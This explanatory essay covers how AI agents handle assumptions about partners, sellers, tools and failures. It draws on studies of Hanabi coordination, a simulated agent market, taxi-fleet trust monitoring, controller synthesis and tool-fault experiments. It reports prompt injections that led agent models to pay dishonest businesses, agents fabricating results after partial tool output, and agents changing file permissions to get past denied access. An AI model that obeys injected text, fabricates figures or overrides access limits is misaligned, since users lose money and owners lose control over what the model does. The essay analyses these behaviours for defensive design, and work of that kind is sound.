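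Other-play prevents only codes that depend on telling the colors apart. Some agents still learned to use any color hint as an instruction to play the fifth card, which works however the colors are shuffled. The method also did worse in larger groups. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, other-play agents scored 23.98 points with their training partners but only 17.36 with agents they had not trained with.

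Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two of the agents. The players averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The group was small, but the players had received no information about either agent.

### Conventions in writing

Agents trained separately with the same program may be more alike than agents from two rival companies. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether small programming differences would undermine other-play. They trained agents for another cooperative card game, Yokai, with 11 versions of the method that differed in details such as the type of neural network. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. The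 small difference is encouraging, but one team wrote all 11 versions, and every agent used other-play.

Partners that use a different method are harder to coordinate with. Besides the cooking game, Chirra and colleagues had language models write programs to play Hanabi, then paired these programs with a bot that follows human players' conventions. The next table compares GPT-6 Astra's programs with agents trained by off-belief learning, a method that restricts how an agent may interpret its partner's past moves.

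| Agent | Score with strangers made the same way | Score with the human-convention bot |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 23.76 | 5.19 |
| Astra's program, without the conventions | 19.43 | 12.09 |
| Astra's program, with the conventions in writing | 21.11 | 19.98 |
| Neural network trained partly to imitate that program | 24.14 | 21.97 |

The bot scores 21.05 when it plays with itself. The off-belief agents did extremely well in the usual test with unfamiliar partners but could barely play with this bot. A plain description of the conventions closed most of the gap for Astra's programs.

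Agents that meet online could avoid misunderstandings by stating what their messages mean. A hotel's agent might write "reserved" for a room it will hold until six o'clock, while the traveler's agent takes the word to mean a confirmed booking. One sentence defining "reserved" at the start of the exchange would prevent the confusion.

A designer should also tell the model that its partner will be a stranger. When Chirra and colleagues instead asked models to score as high as possible with an identical copy, the more capable models wrote more specialized programs, which lost more of their score when paired with programs from other runs.

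Shared background knowledge may have helped the models somewhat, since their training texts probably overlap. Chirra and colleagues found little sign that memory of the cooking game explained the results in it. Astra couldn't name any of the game's six standard kitchens, yet its programs beat all the earlier methods when paired with unfamiliar partners.

### A market run by agents

Unlike partners in Hanabi, sellers have a reason to mislead. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a team at Microsoft (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) built a simulated market to see how well agents cope with sellers. They gave every customer and every business its own AI agent. A customer's agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with them and pay. A business's agent could answer questions and make offers.

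The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. One customer wanted a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. An order counted only if it met every requirement:

customer's gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets all the requirements and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, their value is $22, so a customer who buys them for $10 gains $12 at the right restaurant and loses $10 at one without the required live music.

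When the market showed each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total gain for customers. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more businesses. Going from three search results to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better.

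Every model strongly favored the first offer it received. Depending on the model and the type of business, agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, and in many cases they almost never accepted the third. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased, took the first offer from building contractors 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

Bansal and colleagues warn that in a market where agents take the first offer, businesses would gain more by answering faster than by improving what they sell. However, a related test of whether agents favored the top search result used three identical businesses. If the offers in the first-offer test were also equally good, customers lost nothing when their agents took the first one. The results would then show that agents don't wait to compare offers, but not how much they lose by not waiting.

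The loss could be substantial where offers differ. Suppose hotels quote prices between $400 and $500, all equally likely. The first quote averages $450, while the lowest of three averages $425, so waiting for two more saves $25 on average. An agent that accepts the first offer assumes by default that later ones won't be better. A designer can replace that assumption with a rule, such as collecting offers until the agent has three or until ten minutes have passed, and then choosing.

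The researchers also let businesses lie in their descriptions. Some invented awards or satisfied customers, and others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Some descriptions contained a *prompt injection*, text disguised as an instruction to the customer's agent, such as an order to always choose that restaurant.

All of these had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though a strong injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. Injections often led GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send every payment to the dishonest business. The two small models also paid more to businesses that merely invented awards or popularity.

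Sonnet 4.5 also took the first offer every time in some conditions. A model that resists lies can still accept prices too readily, so a designer needs to test for both problems.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the simulated businesses never learned from experience, whereas real sellers would soon discover that customers' agents buy from whoever answers first.

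### Copies that make the same mistakes

Two agents negotiating a deal may run on the same model. This makes it easier for each to predict the other, because it can consider what it would do in the other's place. It also makes each easier to exploit. A seller, for example, can privately test a hundred offers on the buyer's model and send the highest price it accepts.

Two agents can also have different goals even if they run on the same model. A hotel's assistant may be a copy of the traveler's agent, but it follows the hotel's instructions.

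Copies of an AI agent that work for the same owner tend to make the same mistakes, as Anthropic's AI shopkeeper and its manager did.

Suppose an agent asks three copies of a model whether a hotel's terms allow free cancellation, and each copy is right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, a unanimous answer would be right 99.9% of the time. But if 8% of hotels word their terms in a way that misleads every copy, and only the remaining errors are random, a unanimous answer would be right 91.5% of the time, hardly better than asking once. More copies wouldn't help much, because the majority would still be wrong about that 8% of hotels.

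A weaker model that errs independently would be more useful than a second copy. If the agent asks one copy that is right 90% of the time and a different model that is right only 80% of the time, and they agree, their answer is right 97.3% of the time (0.72/0.74).

Asking a second copy still exposes nearly all the random errors, but in this example those make up only a fifth of the total. A designer can estimate the fraction of errors that copies share by taking questions one copy got wrong and counting how often another copy gives the same wrong answer. Different models may also share errors if they learned from the same texts, so the designer should run this test on any pair of models before counting their agreement as evidence.

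### When to remove a suspect

When a team member seems unreliable, removing it early risks losing a good worker, but waiting for proof may let it go on doing harm. In *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*, Francos, Garces and colleagues (2026) studied this choice with a simulated fleet of self-driving taxis in central San Francisco, using real records of taxi demand.

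A central planner assigned rides according to where each taxi said it was. Dishonest taxis reported that they were next to a waiting passenger, won the ride and never turned up. In simulations of a fleet with just enough honest taxis to meet demand, a single dishonest taxi made unserved requests pile up without limit.

The researchers' monitor checked how far a taxi's reported position seemed to be from its true one, and whether the taxi picked up its passengers. The position check exposed big lies fairly quickly but often missed small ones. The passenger check took longer but also caught taxis that lied only slightly about their position. The monitor removed a taxi if either kind of evidence was bad enough, cleared it only if both were good, and otherwise kept it at work as a suspect. Using both kinds of evidence gave the lowest overall cost and removed few honest taxis.

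The pickup record shows how slowly trust can fall. Each taxi starts with one point in its favor and one against. A pickup adds a quarter of a point in its favor. A passenger who gives up waiting adds a quarter of a point against the last taxi assigned, and so does failing to make a pickup that should already have happened. The monitor removes a taxi on this evidence only if its favorable share falls to 10% or less. A taxi that never picks anyone up therefore needs at least 32 penalties:

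1 / (1 + 1 + 32 × 0.25) = 0.1

Each successful pickup raises that number by nine. A taxi that completes one ride for every nine penalties would never reach the limit, so it could stay in the fleet permanently unless its position revealed it. Francos and colleagues didn't test taxis that mix good and bad service, which they name as a gap.

Undetected cheating did more harm when the planner looked further ahead. One planner simulated how each assignment would play out over the next 10 minutes or more, assuming that every taxi would do its job. While dishonest taxis were still in the fleet, it could do worse than a simple planner that assigned rides without looking ahead. Once the monitor had removed them, looking ahead could help again. But even with monitoring, looking only 10 minutes ahead was sometimes not enough to clear the backlog.

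Spare capacity also helped. With one dishonest taxi and a 30-minute horizon, the planner that looked ahead beat the simple one when there were 49 honest taxis instead of 35.

Removing a suspect agent early costs less when other agents can cover its work. Suppose a dishonest taxi costs its fleet $600 a day in lost rides, and removing an honest one would cost $200 a day. Removing a suspect then saves money on average if the chance that it is dishonest is above 25% (200/800). If other taxis could cover most of its rides, so that removing an honest taxi would cost only $50 a day, the threshold falls to about 8% (50/650).

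The monitor in these tests removed taxis permanently. Francos and colleagues suggest milder responses, such as suspending a taxi temporarily, giving it fewer assignments or letting it return after good behavior. A booking agent that suspects a travel company's agent could still ask it for quotes but send payments through someone else.

### Orders and information from outside

Some default assumptions about other agents come from the company that made the model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a Chain of Command for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the rules, gives the order as platform, developer, user, guideline and, last, untrusted text. If a message from a stranger's agent counts as untrusted text, a hotel's assistant can't overrule a traveler by telling the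 traveler's agent to cancel the traveler's other bookings.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the document that guides the model's training, favors "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions. This helps when the agent notices that something is unclear, but it may not doubt a skillful lie.

Anthropic also trains Claude to recognize prompt injections, monitors traffic for real attacks and has outsiders test its defenses. It warns that even together these measures don't guarantee protection, and that there is no rigorous standard for comparing how well different agents resist such attacks. Claude can also hand parts of a job to other copies of itself, and Anthropic is still working out how users can follow and steer that work.

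An agent can use a ranking of instructions to decide whom to obey, but not what to believe. A traveler's agent can ignore another agent's instruction to "cancel your other reservation," but it may need the information in "We have one room left at $500," even though the sender has no authority. To decide whether to believe such a claim, the agent has to consider what the sender could gain by lying and how much effort it would take to check.

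The agent also needs to know who sent a message. A sender who claims to represent the traveler's employer shouldn't gain any authority from that claim alone. A digital signature can prove who sent the message, but not that the sender is telling the truth.

### Why toy games may mislead

Researchers often study whether AI agents will cooperate by having language models play simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that such experiments can't provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world. The games are much simpler than real situations, and the models' training data probably included descriptions of them. Changing a game's wording can also change the models' choices, even when the payoffs stay the same. A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test than when it treats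 the stakes as real.

The foundation's most interesting objection is that current models are not very good at pursuing goals. A model may cooperate because it failed to detect that it could gain by cheating, and a more capable successor may detect this. Some of the evidence for this objection is from 2024, and models have improved since. The 2026 Hanabi programs already predict how a partner will respond, but nobody gains by cheating in Hanabi.

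The objection applies less to the Hanabi scores, which measure whether agents can coordinate, not whether they want to. It doesn't apply to the mathematical models of trust and inspection, which don't depend on how language models behave. It applies more to the simulated market, where Sonnet 4.5's resistance to crude lies about restaurants is weak evidence of how it would handle a subtle lie about a large contract.

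As an alternative, the foundation proposes studying one property of an agent at a time. Researchers would study how the property affects interactions between agents, and separately measure how much of it a given agent has. The properties it lists include trustworthiness, the ability to commit to a promise, and how easily others can exploit the agent. Another is "baseline assumptions", meaning what an agent assumes about the unknown properties of other agents. The foundation accepts that the approach could fail if researchers define a property badly or miss an important one, so it would keep simulations to test predictions.

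Researchers could measure an agent's baseline assumptions by watching when it pays for a check. If an agent weighs costs correctly and pays for the earlier $1 check on an unknown seller's $500 room but not on its $20 ticket, it is assuming an error rate between the two break-even points, about one in 450 and one in 18. Testing more prices would narrow the range. Researchers could then repeat the test with a person, a company's software and another AI agent as the seller, to see whether the agent assumes some are more reliable than others.

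## Noticing a failed assumption and recovering

Any assumption about a person, a tool or another agent can turn out to be wrong partway through a plan, so the designer has to decide in advance what the plan should still promise when that happens. Computer scientists have studied this question in *program synthesis*, in which software builds a controller automatically from a formal description of what it must do. The description usually contains an assumption A about the controller's environment and a guarantee G that the controller must meet. The standard task is to build a controller that makes this statement true:

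A → G (if A holds, then G holds)

### A promise with a loophole

An "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so once the environment breaks assumption A, the controller meets its specification whatever it does. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a flight control system built for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. When too many arrive, the system could stop serving planes altogether, even if it could have served them all a little more slowly.

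The controller may even cause the assumption to fail. Bloem and colleagues compare such a controller to a coach who promises to win a match as long as none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep this promise by winning, or by injuring a player near the end.

In a more technical example, a program must answer every request in the next step. Its specification assumes that requests never stop coming and that nobody repeats a request before getting an answer. If the program never answers, its users must either stop asking or ask again. Both break the assumption, so the program meets its specification by doing nothing. Similarly, an agent told to book a room "as long as the hotel replies by noon" could send its message at 11:59, when the hotel would probably reply too late and the agent would no longer have to book.

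An agent can avoid some of these failures by choosing better assumptions. In *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018) argue that an assumption is meaningful only if the environment can satisfy it whatever the agent does. "The hotel replies by noon" fails this test because the agent might write too late, so the agent could instead assume that the hotel replies within an hour of receiving a message.

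### Remedies and a ranking

Bloem and colleagues think a good controller should meet its guarantee when the assumption holds, and as much of the guarantee as it can when the assumption fails. If it can't be certain of success, it should keep trying in case the environment doesn't behave in the worst possible way. It should also help the environment satisfy the assumption, or at least not prevent it from doing so. The table shows some of the remedies they reviewed.

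| Remedy | What the controller does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Error resilience | Keeps its full guarantee through up to k breaches, if it then has time to recover | Promises nothing extra after more breaches |
| Robustness | Lets small breaches cause only small failures | Prepares only for the worst case |
| Best-effort strategies | Keeps trying wherever success is possible | Doesn't help the environment keep the assumption |
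| Handing over to a person | Warns someone before a possible failure | Needs a person who is available |
| Assume-guarantee synthesis | Works with any partner that meets its own specification | Sometimes no such controller exists |

None of the reviewed approaches achieved all four aims. In the handover method, the controller watches whether the environment is following a strategy that could defeat it. It can then warn the person some steps ahead, without raising an alarm every time failure is merely possible. The Uber test car in Arizona, by contrast, warned its operator far too late for her to help.

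*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) ranked controllers by what they can ensure alone and what they need the environment's help to achieve. At the top, the controller can ensure both the assumption and the guarantee. Further down, it can meet the guarantee if the assumption holds, and it always leaves the environment able to keep the assumption. Lower still, it can ensure neither alone but can achieve both with the environment's help. Combining such conditions gives 128 possible levels, but only 14 are distinct and require anything of the controller.

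In one example, a company promises to deal with a customer's broken computer by either delivering a new one or sending a technician who gets the old one working and brings free printing supplies. The contract assumes that traffic jams eventually clear and that a technician who can reach the customer will eventually fix the computer. But the company can also block the road itself. All five behaviors in the table satisfy "if A, then G", where A is the contract's assumptions and G is the company's promise.

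| What the company does | Does the customer get what was promised? | Can the assumptions hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the road and sends nothing | No | No |
| Blocks the road but delivers printing supplies | Only if the computer recovers by itself | No |
| Sends a technician with supplies | Yes, if the assumptions hold | Yes |
| Blocks the road but delivers a new computer | Yes | No |
| Delivers a new computer and leaves the road open | Yes | Yes |

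The last behavior is the best of the five. Neither sending a technician nor delivering a computer while blocking the road ranks above the other, because the first protects the assumptions and the second protects the guarantee.

A controller built with their method also moves up the ranking when events allow. For example, a booking agent may have to rely on a hotel to confirm a room. Once the hotel confirms, the agent can avoid changes that would require another confirmation.

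### Doing one's best

*Best-Effort Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2021) defines what it means to keep trying. One strategy *dominates* another if it succeeds against every environment behavior that the other succeeds against, and against at least one more. A *best-effort strategy* is one that no other strategy dominates. At least one always exists, and if any strategies are certain to succeed, only those are best-effort.

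The comparison covers only environments where the assumption holds. If a designer instead looks for a best-effort way to make "if A, then G" true, the loophole returns. In the paper's Star Wars example, the droid C-3PO has to load boxes at a spaceport, and its captors will dismantle it if it stops while boxes are waiting. Refusing to load the first boxes then counts as a best effort, because it makes the "if" statement true in some worlds where the captors break their own rules. But if the captors follow their rules, they are certain to dismantle C-3PO for refusing.

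To find a best-effort plan, a computer can solve the problem once for an environment that does its worst and once for an environment that helps. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023), in *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains*, combine the two solutions in a simple rule:

- If the agent can be certain of success from its current position, it follows the plan that guarantees success.
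- If it can succeed only with help, it follows a plan that works if the help comes.
- If it can't succeed at all, it takes any permitted action.

In one example, a robot builds an arch from blocks beside a person who can always take it apart. In a sample run, the person helps, so the robot does nothing for a turn. The person then removes a block, the robot puts it back, and they finish the arch. The idle turn shows that a best-effort strategy can waste time, since it only has to avoid throwing away a chance of success.

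Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin proved that finding a best-effort strategy has the same worst-case complexity as the standard task of finding a strategy that is certain to succeed or reporting that none exists. Both can be very hard, because the time can grow roughly as 2^(2^n), where n is the length of the problem description. That number rises from 65,536 at n = 4 to about 4.3 billion at n = 5.

Practical problems may be easier, because the goal is often short even when the description of the world is long. In De Giacomo and colleagues' tests, finding a best-effort plan took only 10–15% longer than finding one that relied on help. Their program could handle 1,000 locations within the 20-minute limit when it had one block to place, but only 10 locations when it had six.

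### A door that may stay shut

Even a best-effort strategy is not required to do anything in particular once the environment breaks the assumption. In *Synthesizing strategies under expected and exceptional environment behaviors*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2020) therefore give the agent two descriptions of the world. One covers only what the designer expects, and the other also includes exceptional behavior, such as a broken machine. They illustrate this with a robot and two elevators.

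Suppose a robot has to get into a building before its battery runs out in 20 minutes. The front door normally opens within 5 minutes of the robot ringing the bell. If it hasn't opened by then, it is broken and will stay shut. The side door is 11 minutes away, and people open it briefly at unpredictable times.

| Plan | If the front door works | If the front door is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the side door | May fail | May succeed between minutes 11 and 20 |
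| Wait at the front door until the battery runs out | Succeeds | Fails |
| Wait 5 minutes, then go to the side door | Succeeds | May succeed between minutes 16 and 20 |

The third plan dominates the second, because waiting longer at a broken door can't help. It is also certain to work in the expected case, unlike going straight to the side door. The researchers proved that such a plan always exists if any plan is certain to work in the expected case. An agent can therefore prepare for the assumption to fail without giving up certain success when it holds, though the theorem ignores differences in time and money.

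The robot could also wait 8 minutes before leaving. The theory treats this plan and leaving after 5 minutes as equally best-effort, because the description doesn't rule out a side door that opens only for a robot that left after 8 minutes. Leaving after 5 minutes is the common-sense choice, since it leaves more time at the side door, and it becomes the better plan in the theory too if the designer adds that the side door's timing doesn't depend on the robot. *Synthesizing Best-effort Strategies under Multiple Environment Specifications* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to several assumptions, which may contradict each other.

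### When the agent doesn't notice

The robot can see that the door is shut, but an agent that gets half a list from a database may not notice anything wrong. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested how LLM agents cope with visible and hidden faults. They gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks and a set of eight tools, including a file reader, a database, a web service and a calculator. Each task could be solved another way if one tool failed.

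The researchers introduced nine types of fault: timeouts, denied permissions, missing items, garbled output, partial results, network errors, login demands, locked databases and programs that ended with an error. They compared each final answer with the truth. They counted an answer as fabricated if it stated wrong or unsupported values as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent reported a problem or gave no result. The table covers 2,100 runs with a planned fault.

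| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| All four | 45.6% | 37.1% | 17.3% |

Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often, so a designer needs to measure both recovery and fabrication. None of these models was among the strongest of late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

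Partial results caused the most trouble. In one case, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750, because the tool had returned only half of the rows and the agent added up just those. Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs with this fault, compared with 15.3% when the system denied permission. The rate is probably higher for runs where the fault actually damaged the data, since it sometimes changed nothing.

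To check that the content of the tool's reply affected how often agents fabricated, the researchers varied only that content and kept the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after an empty one and 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that most fabrication begins when an agent accepts bad data on first contact, rather than after a series of failed attempts to recover. In 91% of runs with partial or garbled results, agents repeated the call at most once. But repeating it would probably not have helped, because these faults were set to return damaged data every time. The agents needed a different check, such as a query counting the database's rows. In this test, the count would have come through intact, because the fault couldn't shorten a one-row result.

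### What checking achieved

The researchers also added a monitor that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model. After an error appeared, the monitor reviewed each step and could suggest a correction. Before the agent submitted its answer, ordinary code checked whether the main values appeared in any tool's output and recalculated totals, averages and counts from the rows. A language model then checked only whether the agent had answered the right question. If an answer failed a check, the agent could revise it once.

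The next table compares the monitor with two simpler changes.

| Setup | Correct | Fabricated | Fabricated with partial results |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| No step-by-step reasoning | 45.5% | 25.6% | 52% |
| Instruction never to fabricate | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Monitor, with only code checking the final answer | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |

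The full monitor was the most effective, but it made an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run to review steps, in runs where the agent took about 11 steps. Over 100 runs with a fault, it made roughly 640 extra calls and produced 11 more correct answers and six or seven fewer fabrications. Checking the final answer added at most one more call per run. The monitor also made Haiku more cautious, lowering its correct answers by 5.7 points and its fabrications by 6.9.

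Using code for the final check mattered because a language model can't reliably judge an answer it has no way to verify. An early version of the monitor asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct.

Even the full monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial results, because it started reviewing steps only after an error message. The code didn't detect the fault either, because $32,000 was the correct total of the rows the agent had received.

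### What a working fallback needs

The $32,000 error shows why an agent should state its assumptions. The agent relied on having every row but didn't record this in its plan, so it had no reason to count them. An agent should also give each assumption a time limit. As Bloem and colleagues point out, nobody can observe the failure of an assumption that something will happen "eventually", because it may still happen later. If the agent assumes "the hotel will confirm within an hour" rather than just "the hotel will confirm", it can tell after an hour whether the assumption failed.

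The agent also needs a signal that the assumption has failed. An error message provides one automatically, but a partial result doesn't, so the designer has to add a check, such as comparing the number of rows received with the number expected. The monitor took no action in 224 runs because it relied on an error message that never came.

An agent that notices a failure needs a safe state to return to, from which it can try another route or stop without doing harm. In 129 runs of one study, agents repeated a visibly failing call three or more times although the fault was permanent. They reached the correct answer in 10.9% of these runs, even though every task had another route. They rarely fabricated anything, but noticing the problem wasn't enough to solve it. Each run used a fresh copy of the files, so the study doesn't show what agents do when a mistake has lasting effects, such as a payment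 they can't recover.

To reach a safe state, an agent should also respect limits that someone may have set on purpose. When the researchers let agents change file permissions, DeepSeek's success on tasks with denied permission rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Changing permissions was harmless in the test, but an agent in a real company might open a file that its owner had deliberately locked.

Finally, the agent has to report honestly what happened. Otherwise, whoever receives the $32,000 figure has no reason to question it. The instruction never to fabricate cut fabrication from about 15% to 6% when the system denied permission, but it didn't help with partial results, which an agent can't report unless it notices them.

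For the trip to Vienna, the designer could write the four parts down like this:

| Assumption | Signal that it has failed | Safe state | Report to the traveler |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hotel confirms the right nights within an hour | No reply after an hour, or the wrong nights | A refundable room elsewhere and no payment to this hotel | Which hotel failed to confirm and which room the agent is holding |
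| The flight search returns every result it found | Fewer flights in the list than in the stated total | Nothing booked | The list is incomplete, so a cheaper flight may exist |
| The payment service sends a receipt within five minutes | No receipt | No second payment until the agent knows what happened to the first | The payment may or may not have gone through |

The designer should test these fallbacks before anyone depends on them, because programmers can leave the code for rare faults unfinished, as Zyzzyva's programmers did. The designer could simulate a booking site that withholds a confirmation, shortens a list or loses a receipt, and check whether the agent ends up in the safe state and tells the traveler why.
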